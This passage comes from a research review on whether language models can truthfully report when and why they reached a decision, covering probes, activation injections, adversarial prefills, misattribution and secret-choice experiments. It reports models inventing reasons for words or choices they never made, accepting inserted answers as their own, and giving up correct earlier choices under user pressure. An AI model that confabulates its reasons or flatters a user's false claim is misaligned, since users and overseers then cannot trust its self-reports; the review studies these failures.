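Han and colleagues then replaced a whole set of activations just before the model named candidate B, using activations from just before it named another candidate in the same trace. The model named that other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the inserted activations came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. This fits the idea that being about to name a candidate is separate from deciding on it. But they treat the result as exploratory,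 and the effect on the next word is close to what one would expect from copying the activations that produce it.

The objection applies most strongly to probes placed midway through a trace that discusses several options. It is weaker for readings taken before the first sentence, because the model usually begins by restating the question. One of Boppana and colleagues' examples also counts against it. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe favoured option B with over 90% confidence from the start, while DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. If the probe had been detecting upcoming mentions, its prediction should have changed as the text moved from option to option.

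### A decision that forms during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, the study of when to intervene in a conversation, a probe predicted Qwen3-8B's decision with an AUC of only 0.664 before the model wrote any reasoning. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversation got 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

The researchers also trained a version of the same model to decide immediately, without reasoning. Probes on its activations over the prompt predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.997, while a text-only classifier reached 0.621. The probes could therefore detect an early decision in this task when the model had made one, which makes their weak result on the reasoning version more persuasive.

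The high score at the end is harder to interpret because by then the trace may include an explicit statement that the assistant should stay silent, and the probe may just be detecting that statement. It is safer to conclude only that the decision was not readable at the start, and to leave open when it formed.

The text-only comparison also matters for claims of early decisions. For example, when a request comes with an empty list of tools, anyone who reads it can predict that the model won't call a tool. A high AUC on such examples is weak evidence that the model has decided anything.

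### Comparing activations and text at each step

Li and colleagues found that internal commitment and the written answer coincided on 61.9% of steps. For their main measure, they used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens takes activations from a layer and applies the model's own final conversion into word scores, skipping the remaining layers. They count a step as internally committed if the correct answer gets a probability above 0.3, and as committed in the text if the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the trace so far.

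Suppose a trace has ten steps, the internal signal crosses the threshold at step 3, and the answer appears in the text at step 8. The two measures disagree on steps 3 to 7, so alignment is 50%. The 61.9% figure is an average of results that ranged from 4% for one model on a planning task to 92% for another on exam questions.

The average does not show that models decide early 38.1% of the time, because alignment in the example would also be 50% if the text came first and the internal signal followed at step 8. The text measure counts any mention of the right answer, so a trace that lists the options may qualify. The logit lens estimates which word comes next, so it is open to the problem that Han and colleagues describe. Some of the variation also looks like a quirk of measurement. For example, Qwen2.5-14B scored 19% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 90% on the same set of exam questions.

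Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0% of them, the internal signal barely changed during the step, and the researchers interpret these as text written after the model had settled on an answer. But 85% of these cases occurred without "premature convergence", the paper's term for the signal settling on the answer at least two steps before the text states it. It is therefore hard to see how most of them could have followed an early decision.

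There is stronger evidence that these steps contributed little to the answer. Replacing their text changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and cutting the trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. Showing that a step was unnecessary for the answer doesn't establish when the model reached that answer.

### What a probe can and cannot date

When a probe succeeds early in a trace, the answer was predictable by then, but the reasoning that followed may still have been able to change it. On the anachronism task, for example, probes could read the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with a version edited to support the opposite answer, and between 52% and 78% of answers changed, depending on the model.

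A probe's failure to find an answer also doesn't show that the model was still undecided. Judging by a single-token probe in *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 would have seemed undecided for most of each MMLU trace, but an attention probe on the same activations was right 88% of the time. So the first position where a probe can read the information shows only that it had appeared by then, and a better probe may always find it earlier.

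The evidence for an early decision is strongest when a large model answers a question it can answer from memory. In these cases, probes and forced answers agree from the start, and stopping early loses little accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU once the probe was 95% confident, they kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. The evidence for real deliberation is strongest when the model needs intermediate results that it hasn't yet written down, as in two-step arithmetic, or when it can't make the decision well without reasoning, as in *Why2Speak*. Li and colleagues found the poorest alignment where reasoning helped accuracy most, which complicates this picture somewhat, but the correlation was moderate and depended heavily on a single planning benchmark.

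These patterns are averages over many questions, while a timing report concerns a single trace. The malaria question looks like one a large model could answer from memory, so a reply of "near the end" deserves some suspicion. But a late date would have been correct for DeepSeek-R1's trace on an MMLU question about what a line of Python 3 code would print. After the model had considered each option, the probe gave one answer about 90% confidence. At step 38 the model identified a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

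## Asking a model where its activations were changed

Nobody knows exactly when DeepSeek-R1 settled on its answer to the Python question, because probes and forced answers only estimate the moment. Libet and colleagues had the same problem timing urges, so they calibrated their clock with a skin pulse. Injection allows a similar check on a model. Researchers add a vector to the activations at one place in a text, leave the words unchanged, and ask the model where the change is. They know the correct answer because they chose the place, and the model can't find it by rereading the text.

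### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta:

1. Pick ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and number them.
2. Choose a concept, such as origami. Take the model's activations for that word and subtract its average activations for unrelated words, which gives a vector.
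3. Add the vector, at one layer, to every token of one sentence.
4. Ask the model which sentence has the injected thought, and take the number from 1 to 10 with the highest score as its answer.
5. Repeat with the vector in each of the other nine sentences.

A model that always answers "3" gets 10%. Llama reached 88% when the vector was added at layer 2. Its accuracy fell to 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4, and was no better than chance from layer 11 onwards. Llama also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

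These results come from the best settings. In a follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model located every injection at its best combination of layer and strength, but averaged only 16.8% across all combinations. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 9.6% before training on examples of the task and 60.6% after.

The injection layer matters because the model needs the remaining layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. In a five-sentence version with the injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention most strongly towards the altered sentence. But the logit lens, applied to the last token, gave the right number only 28% of the time at layer 4, and its accuracy rose gradually to 72% by layer 20. The disturbance also shrinks as it passes through the layers.

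The test marks each answer as right or wrong, so it doesn't measure the size and direction of an error as a clock calibration does. A model that always named the sentence after the altered one would score close to zero, even though its reports would be grounded and easy to correct.

### Why yes/no questions mislead

Asking the model whether anything changed at all seems simpler. Hahami and colleagues asked, "Did you detect an injected thought at SENTENCE 1?" Without an injection, the model's score for "YES" was 3.96 below its score for "NO". They counted a detection whenever the injection raised the score for "YES" relative to "NO". With the strongest vector at layer 0, this happened in 97.3% of trials.

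They then made the same injections and asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The score for "YES" rose by 3.22 relative to "NO" on these questions, compared with 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999. The injection pushed the model towards "YES" whatever the question, which accounts for all of the apparent detection. A rise of 3.19 still leaves "NO" ahead by 0.77 on average, so the push didn't change the usual answer.

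Asking for a location avoids this problem, because a bias towards "yes" doesn't favour sentence 7 over sentence 4. Larger models may also be less prone to this bias. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 similar factual questions, and the injections did not make them say "yes" more often.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found little general bias towards "yes" in two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, but they did find a narrower bias towards agreeing with strange claims. With one injection setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it answered yes in 16% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. It reported its own injections clearly more often only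 at some layers, and the later experiments concentrate on those.

### Whether there was a change, and where

Zou and colleagues let the model answer "none" as well as naming one of their ten token positions, so their test covers both whether there was a change and where. The vectors they added were three to six times as large as the activations already there. They took the answer from the model's scores for the first token of its reply, so the model had no earlier reply text to use as a clue. These are averages over six sets of labels, which were digits, letters and number words, each in order and shuffled:

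| Model | Correct position after an injection | Change reported when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. Results varied widely between labels, which the averages do not show. With shuffled digits, for example, Llama reported a change on 87% of the unaltered prompts. The accuracy figures are also favourable, because Zou and colleagues used the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately in preliminary tests.

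To find out which parts of the model produce these answers, the researchers ran each prompt with and without an injection and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from one run into the other. A search procedure picked 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3–4% of each model's total. Copying these heads' outputs from the run without an injection into the run with one raised the share of "none" answers from 24–38% to 61–82%. Copying in the other direction raised the share of answers naming a position from 11–37% to 42–69%, even though nothing had been injected in those runs. The researchers call these gate heads, although the search ran separately for each direction and the two resulting sets shared only about half their heads.

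The router heads are the one or two heads in a later layer that select the position, and the researchers had redirected them in their other experiment. To separate their role from that of the gate heads, the researchers took an unaltered run and copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position (say, 3) and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another (say, 7). The three models named the position from the router heads' run (7) 38–40% of the time and the position from the gate heads' run (3) only 3–5% of the time.

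The router heads did not restore normal reporting by themselves. When the researchers gave the gate heads their unaltered outputs and took the router heads' outputs from an altered run, the models still answered "none" 54–76% of the time. A model can therefore have information about where a change occurred and still report no change. It can also report a change because of one event and take the location from another. If reports about decisions work similarly, which these experiments don't test, a model could correctly register that it had decided but base its report of when it decided on something else.

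### Information the model does not report

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers with what a probe could read from its activations just before it answered. The model had nine sentences to choose from, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The main model tested was OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies saved throughout its training.

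| Stage of training | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0 | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe could locate the injection almost perfectly, while the model answered at chance. Part of this gap is expected, because the probe was trained on 288 labelled examples, whereas the model had none in its prompt and may not yet have been able to understand the question. That doesn't explain the released model's results, since it did well when the injection was at layer 0 but located only 37.7% of injections at layer 6. The probe still located most of the layer 6 injections, so the information was available. A model's failure to report something at one setting is therefore weak evidence that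 it can't report it at all.

The first row shows that a probe can recover some of the location even before the model has learned anything. Rubin and colleagues then tested networks with random weights, leaving out the question about which sentence they had altered. After very strong injections, a probe just after the nine sentences identified the altered one 31.5% of the time. After another 256 tokens of neutral text, its accuracy was still 21.5%, compared with about 11% without an injection. Attention carries traces of earlier tokens forward even with random weights, and blocking attention from the altered sentence removed the trace completely.

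This makes success on the task less impressive. The model still has to learn to turn the trace into an answer, but ordinary attention gives it access to the trace. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model could locate injections without any general ability to inspect its own computation. They have not shown that the model uses the same information as the probe.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

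In their main experiment, Lederman and Mahowald told each model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Across 821 concepts, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, and correctly named at most 14%. It reported no injected thoughts in 30 control runs.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", and most were common, concrete and pleasant words. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, it should have made related mistakes, such as guessing "paper" for origami. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is.

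They suggest that correct guesses arise because the injection continues during the reply and gradually pushes the model towards talking about the concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply on average, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When they ended the injection before the reply began, Qwen still detected it about as often. It mentioned the right concept much less often after injections at layer 50 and beyond, but the rate did not change significantly for layers 20 to 40. Continued pushing may therefore not explain every correct guess.

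Lederman and Mahowald compare this with an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In their reading, people notice that something unusual has happened in their thinking, then make up what it was. Similarly, a model could have some signal that its state changed around sentence 22, and so give an accurate timing report, while its basis report is invented.

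### Immediate and delayed questions

In these tests the question comes almost immediately after the injection, whereas a user asks about a decision after the model has finished reasoning and answered. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, set out to compare the two situations. In the immediate condition, the model gets the question before it has written anything, and in the delayed condition, after it has completed a task. A variant of the delayed condition also hides the task and the model's output, so the model can't look there for signs of a disturbance.

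Ferrara scored the reports with d′, a measure from psychophysics that compares how often a model reports a change in altered and unaltered runs:

d′ = z(reports in altered runs) − z(reports in unaltered runs)

Here z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. If the two rates are equal, d′ is 0, however high they are. This matters for a model like Mistral-7B, which in one set of 74 pairs of runs reported a change 95% of the time with an intervention and 90% of the time without one. Its d′ was 0.37 in that small set and 0.02 in a larger set of 3,646 pairs.

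The immediate condition gave a d′ of 0.017 and the variant with hidden context gave 0.026, both indistinguishable from chance. These results cannot show whether the information fades, because Ferrara had not yet implemented a real delay and the "delayed" runs only hid the context. Even a real delay could not have shown a drop in accuracy, because the immediate reports were already at chance.

Two results give some indirect evidence about delay. Lederman and Mahowald show that a model can still detect an injection after it ends, but only over the short distance from the question to the reply. Rubin and colleagues use a longer gap of 256 tokens, but they measure what a probe can read in an untrained network. Neither result covers the thousands of tokens that may separate a decision from a question about it.

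None of the eight models tested, which had up to 15 billion parameters, could reliably report whether a run had been altered. A probe on the same activations distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of intervention. The copy classified all 200 test runs correctly, so the method could detect accurate reports when a model gave them.

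Differences in method may explain why Ferrara found so little when others found a lot. Ferrara's interventions mostly zeroed, rescaled or replaced activations instead of adding a concept, and the main question was whether anything had changed. None of the interventions was in the first few layers, where Hahami and colleagues' model did best.

Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 in runs where its activations had been altered and 0.86 in runs where they had not. This was the strongest of eight such results, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that asking only for a yes or no can miss information in the model's stated confidence.

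### Introspection or anomaly detection

Singh and colleagues object that a model in these experiments may be responding to anything unusual, whether or not someone has altered its activations. To test this, they added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had rarely reported injections in ordinary control runs, but they often did in this condition. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

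This is good evidence that the models don't know where a disturbance came from, but weaker evidence that they aren't monitoring themselves, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A system could represent its own state correctly without knowing what caused it, and the obsessive prompt presumably changed the model's state too.

Zou and colleagues argue against a general anomaly detector because their models ignored random vectors. When the injected vectors were random but the same size as the concept vectors, the models gave the correct location in only 0–7% of trials and reported changes about as rarely as they did with no injection. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to locate and a layer and strength that suited concepts, while they used every random vector they drew.

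Other models do respond to random changes. In Rubin and colleagues' test at layer 6, OLMo located 33% of random vectors and 43% of concept vectors. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a disturbance was present in a single sentence. Most answered yes at least 96% of the time with the strongest random noise and at most 12.6% of the time with none. Yes/no answers are harder to interpret than locations, however.

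Evidence about how detection works counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the injection just pushes the model towards saying yes. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the injection activates one group of internal features, which then suppress a second group that normally makes the model answer "No". Zou and colleagues' gate heads suggest a similar arrangement. Macar and colleagues caution that the setting is highly artificial and that the same mechanism may not support other kinds of self-report.

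The two readings are largely compatible. A detector that registers "something is odd at sentence 6" from activations alone gives reports that satisfy three of Lindsey's four conditions, though it doesn't need the second-order process that Singh and colleagues look for. For anyone using timing reports, it matters more whether the detector responds to anything besides disturbances.

### Why dating a decision is different

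Kang and colleagues' fifth participant could time beeps accurately, but his reports of when he made a decision failed their test. Similarly, a model could locate every injection and still be unable to report when it settled on malaria.

An injection is foreign to the model's normal processing and is often several times as large as the activations around it. Because a decision is part of normal processing, an anomaly detector may find nothing unusual at sentence 22, even if the model settled on its answer there.

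The two tasks also differ because an injection at sentence 6 is a fact about sentence 6 alone, while whether sentence 22 is the commitment point depends on every later sentence. The activations at sentence 22 can't record this, since the model computed them before the later sentences existed. To report the commitment point from its activations, the model would have to recover which answer it favoured at many sentences and find the last switch, which isn't tested by having it pick the odd one out of ten sentences.

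Depth may be another obstacle, because models locate injections best in the first few layers. A preference for one answer may become available only in the middle or late layers, leaving fewer layers to turn it into a report. But a model may be better at reading its own ordinary states than vectors added by someone else. Zou and colleagues found that the concepts a model located well differed from the others more in how well the change they caused matched what the gate heads read than in how large that change was. A real preference for an answer might match even better, but none of these experiments tested one.

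The text in the injection tests is also the same wherever the activations are changed, so a model can't use it to locate the change, although text is usually the easiest evidence of timing. A model could therefore fail every injection test and still work out when it made its malaria decision by rereading the trace.

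## Asking a model about outputs and choices that were not its own

Rereading a trace only works if the text records what the model did, but a developer can insert text, called a prefill, into the model's turn. For example, a developer can write "C, malaria" when the model was about to answer B, then ask it when it settled on C. The model should disown C if it reports from its earlier state, but if it reconstructs its decision from the transcript, it will probably accept C as its own and say when and why it chose it. Researchers have run versions of this test with single words, preferences between two texts, and a number that the model was supposed to keep secret.

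### Disowning a prefilled word

Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word they thought about when they read it. Lindsey then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

They were right, but this isn't evidence that they had access to an earlier state. Bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting, so anyone who read the conversation could have given the same answer.

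Lindsey therefore left the text unchanged and injected a vector for the concept of bread into the activations on the sentence, so that the model represented bread before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then denied less often that the word was its own. When it accepted the word as its own, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one example, the reason was so strange that the model then withdrew its claim.

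The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentence and word, five injection strengths and a range of layers. A second Claude model judged whether the model disowned the word in each reply. Lindsey presents the rates only as graphs and describes the drop as significant in a band of layers slightly past the middle of the model. Injecting about two-thirds of the way through the model, which worked best when Lindsey asked models to detect injected concepts directly, did not produce this drop. The two abilities therefore probably rely on different mechanisms.

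Three controls make the result more convincing. Injecting the concept of some other word did not have the same effect, so disturbing the activations wasn't enough. Injecting bread after the prefill, on the tokens of the question, didn't work either, though it should have if an active concept of bread simply made the model more willing to claim the word. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, which suggests that the injection had not overwritten the text the model was reading.

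The first control also answers part of Singh and colleagues' objection that models may only register that something is unusual. An unrelated concept is just as unusual as a matching one, but only the matching one made the model accept the word. Their other requirement, a process that represents the model's own processing, remains unmet. Lindsey proposes that the model checks how likely the word was given the earlier activations, which it could do without representing anything about itself.

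The evidence for weaker models is less convincing. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects and many other Claude models showed smaller ones, but Lindsey compared models by each one's largest drop across all strengths and layers. With 50 trials per setting, the largest of many noisy differences will usually be above zero even if the injection has no effect.

It is also unclear which earlier state the model's answer relied on. Lindsey derived the vectors from activations recorded just before a model talks about a concept, so injecting one might resemble a plan to say the word. But the injection covered the whole sentence, so it might instead have made the sentence seem to be about bread. The model would then be checking whether "bread" suited the sentence rather than recalling a plan to say it. Either way, the answer depended on activations from before the word, but it was still false because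 the model had never chosen "bread".

### When the model makes the comparison

Opus 4.1 might have detected the mismatch as soon as the word appeared, or only when Lindsey asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-70B in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They wrote eight pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair matched in length. One left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other named it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response, then asked it to finish the response and say whether researchers had written the beginning.

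For the tokens of the user's request, they replaced the numbers that the model stores for attention with those from the other request in the pair. The visible text stayed the same. They did this in two situations:

- The model had answered the open request with a topic of its own and correctly reported no prefill. After they swapped in the numbers from the haggis request, it reported a prefill that had never happened. This worked for all eight pairs.
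- The researchers had prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request, and the model correctly reported a prefill. Across the five pairs they tested, it gave this verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 for four pairs and to 0.16 for the fifth.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to assess it. Llama therefore makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict, using numbers stored earlier. So a model can work out a report after the fact and still draw on its earlier state, as long as that state is still stored.

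G. and Lindsey interpret the stored numbers as a record of what the model intended to write about, but the numbers also carry the request. A model that in effect reads "Describe haggis" above an answer about pizza has reason to doubt that the answer was its own, whatever it had planned to write. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the planned topic without changing the request. The reported success on all eight pairs is also somewhat generous, because a pair counts if the swap worked from any of several starting points. Starting from the first token of the answer, the swap worked for five pairs.

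The model's stated reasons may not match what drove its verdicts. In one transcript without a swap, Llama correctly reported a prefill and explained that a phrase was "slightly more elaborate than my typical language". The instructions had suggested looking for changes in style, but the swaps changed the verdict without changing the style.

### Recognising text without reporting it

A model can also respond differently to its own text without saying so. G. and Lindsey measured this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its next-token probabilities over many options and zero when it is certain:

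H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Five chat models each read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This gap was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Llama's base version, which had not been trained as an assistant, had no such gap.

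"Recognition" may be too strong a word for this, since a model tends to assign high probability to its own wording and can continue likely text more confidently. The difference still carries information about who wrote the text, but Llama's verdicts don't appear to depend on it. G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into the part that lay along the internal directions for entropy and surprise and the part that didn't. Adding only the first left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect.

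Studies that ask models to pick out their own writing have had mixed results. Lindsey reports that Panickssery and colleagues found models could do this to some extent, while Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found that models could not do it consistently. Models in the second study instead chose whichever answer they judged best.

Reports about prefills are unreliable too. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open-weight models about responses that began with inserted text. They focused on cases where the insertion had changed how the model behaved. On average, the models described 25.3% of these responses as intended. Even Qwen3-14B, which best distinguished prefilled from natural responses, described 12.7% of the prefilled ones as intended. The smallest models either barely distinguished the two or described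 prefilled responses as intended more often than natural ones.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the larger Qwen models nearly always answered no, whether or not anyone had. When models did deny that a response was theirs, they mostly objected to its content. Anyone reading the text could do the same, and this approach would miss an unobjectionable inserted answer, such as "C, malaria".

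### Choice blindness in people

People also defend choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), participants saw pairs of faces and chose the more attractive one. In some trials, the researchers secretly presented the rejected face as the chosen one and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants detected only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

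A British Psychological Society digest reports that people's explanations for swapped choices were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those for real ones. Johansson told the society that later interviews confirmed the effect, and that people had not just been afraid to say something odd was going on. The researchers' *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) describes the method as a way to get between a person's decision and its outcome. The method lets experimenters know that the reasons a person gives cannot explain the choice, which they usually have no way to know.

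The participants had made a real choice, so the correct answer was "I picked the other one." Their reports instead matched the apparent outcome, much as people's reported decision times shifted with a delayed beep in Banks and Isham's experiment.

However, people may notice a swap without objecting to it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the procedure with 50 people who compared pairs of AI-written replies. Wu swapped four of each person's 20 choices, and people explicitly objected to only 9% of the swaps. One participant had preferred an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When Wu swapped in the other reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

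But some people who did not object gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen. Nine people who never objected during the task could describe the manipulation when asked afterwards. They presumably had some memory of their real choice, or at least a suspicion, but their explanations during the task did not reveal it.

### Telling a model that it preferred the other response

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, using 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose a reply, and the user then made a remark about the choice and asked for an explanation. The model's first answer stayed in context. Wu varied what that answer contained and what the user said:

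| Condition | Model's first answer | User's remark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Choice and reasons | Calmly names the other reply as the model's preference | Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and six accepted it 4.1–33.0% of the time |
| Control | Choice and reasons | Names the correct reply, in the same words | Baseline for the effect of asking again |
| Pressure | Choice and reasons | Names the correct reply but urges the model to reconsider | Median acceptance of 91.4% across 13 models |
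| Choice only | Choice without reasons | Calmly names the other reply as the model's preference | Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models |

(The pressure result leaves out two models because a coding error had mixed misattribution into that condition.)

Some explanations resembled the human ones. DeepSeek-V3 first chose reply B, saying that B returned to practical steps and that reply A was unhelpful and repetitive. After the user told the model that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and called B confusing.

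The conditions help to separate failing to notice the misattribution from deferring to the user. The control accounts for models changing their answer simply because someone asks again. Nine models almost always corrected the misattribution, so they could retrieve their earlier choice. Yet most models gave up their choice when the user pressed them, which looks like deference rather than forgetting. Giving way under pressure isn't necessarily a false report about the past, because a model can prefer A now without claiming that it preferred A before.

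The results for the six models that accepted the misattribution more often are harder to interpret. These models may not have checked their earlier answer, or they may have noticed the conflict and gone along with the user. Models deferred so often in the pressure condition that accepting the misattribution is weak evidence that a model failed to notice it. A neutral question such as "Which reply did you choose?" would test retrieval better because it gives the model no claim to agree with.

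Wu concludes that models detect the swap by shallow text matching. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, which accepted the swapped choice 1.5% of the time when its first answer included reasons and 51.7% of the time when it didn't. The label naming its original choice was still in context, so it had the information it needed but often didn't use it. Only four models, including DeepSeek-R1, showed a clear rise. Six others detected the misattribution almost perfectly with or without the reasons, and one accepted it less often without them. Wu suggests that the six reread the original replies, which would also be a way of reconstructing the choice.

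Models were more likely to accept a misattribution if their first preference had been weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with a human annotator's choice. This doesn't directly measure how strongly the model held the preference, so the result might mean that models abandon poor choices more easily than good ones.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tend to stick to an earlier answer when they can see it and the prompt presents it as their own. This tendency largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size. If models rely on such labels to identify their own answers, false labels should often mislead them.

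### Asking about a secret choice that was never made

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) examined a case where the model had made no choice, unlike Wu's models and the human participants. The prompt gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly, reveal nothing and respond only with "DONE". The experimenter's software wrote "DONE" for them. Later the user asked which option the model had chosen.

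Suppose a thousand copies of the model have reached the point just after "DONE". They have all processed the same tokens, so their activations match. If one copy later answers 3 and another answers 7, they can't have secretly chosen different numbers beforehand, because they were identical until the software picked a token for the answer. In the experiment, the models' answers were spread across the ten options.

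If the user asks such a model when it made its secret choice, the only accurate reply is that it hasn't chosen yet. "As soon as you asked" and "after comparing the options" both describe an event that didn't happen. Once the model has answered 7, it could truthfully say that it settled on the number as it answered, but that is a new, public choice rather than the secret one the user asked about. The signed error of any time it reports for the secret choice is undefined, because there is no true time to subtract.

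The conclusion would be less clear if the model had a strong favourite. If every copy would answer 7, one could argue that the choice already exists after "DONE", just as forced answering can place a commitment point before the first sentence. Open requests may produce similar favourites. When G. and Lindsey sampled 50 responses to each of eight open requests, the chat version of Llama concentrated on one topic much more than the base version did. But a shared favourite can't explain why one copy answers 3 and another 7.

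Shkolnikov then added "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" to the prompt, and the models now gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to 8. When asked for the number at that position instead of the position, they answered correctly in all 160 cases. In another version, the software sampled a choice from the model's own probabilities and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers favoured that choice in about 99% of cases.

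These controls show that the models could follow the game and report a secret they had been given. The secret was written in the text, so the controls don't show that the models had access to anything beyond it.

The same method tests basis reports. When the prompt also supplied a reason for the choice, such as that 8 is an even-numbered option, the models repeated it. They still gave explanations when the choice had come from random sampling. Such an explanation might describe something that made an option more likely in general, but it can't account for why one copy got 3 and another got 7, because only the random draw differed.

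A model that never made a choice can also appear to change its mind. In Shkolnikov's illustration, successive questions get the answers 3, 7, 1 and 8 if no secret exists, and 8 every time if the prompt contains one. As Shkolnikov recounts, Yifan Luo and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied rats) had interpreted similar changes as a drifting internal belief. But each question adds text, which changes the model's state. In Shkolnikov's game, the scripted answers gradually ruled out every option except 8, so the model would favour 8 on later questions even if it had never chosen it.

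*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) uses a related check. A model agrees to pick a secret word, and after some guesses the researchers split the conversation into branches and ask about a different candidate word in each. A model that holds one secret word should confirm only that word, while one that decides afresh in every branch may confirm several words or none.

Neither test rules out secret choices by models that reason before they reply. If such a model writes "I'll take 66" in a hidden trace, it has chosen a number, and different copies can choose different ones. If the software then drops the trace and leaves only "DONE", the model has no record of a number, like Shkolnikov's model, even though it did choose one.

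### Telling access from reconstruction

Of these experiments, only Lindsey's injection and the swaps by G. and Lindsey changed an earlier state without changing the text. Both changed the report, which is evidence that the model had access to something outside the text. However, the swaps might show only that the model used its internal version of the request.

The misattribution and secret-choice tests can't provide that evidence because they didn't alter internal states independently of the text. Wu's models could have taken the answer from their own earlier reply when they corrected the user. Shkolnikov's models took the planted secret from the prompt. When there was no secret, they produced a number when asked, but this was not a reconstruction of an earlier choice.

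Singh and colleagues show that a model can easily seem to have access to its own activations when it is relying only on the text. They re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input, before any of the model's layers had processed it, did as well as the models or better. When the researchers removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

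Access to an earlier state also doesn't make the rest of a model's report true. Opus 4.1 was most willing to claim "bread" as its own word when its earlier activations contained the concept, so its claim did depend on them. But it invented the reason it gave for thinking of bread, since the concept was there only because Lindsey had inserted it.

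## Comparing stated reasons with causes known in advance

Lindsey exposed an invented reason by injecting "bread" into a model's activations. Experimenters can also expose invented reasons without changing activations. They add a known cause to what a person or model sees, measure its effect, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

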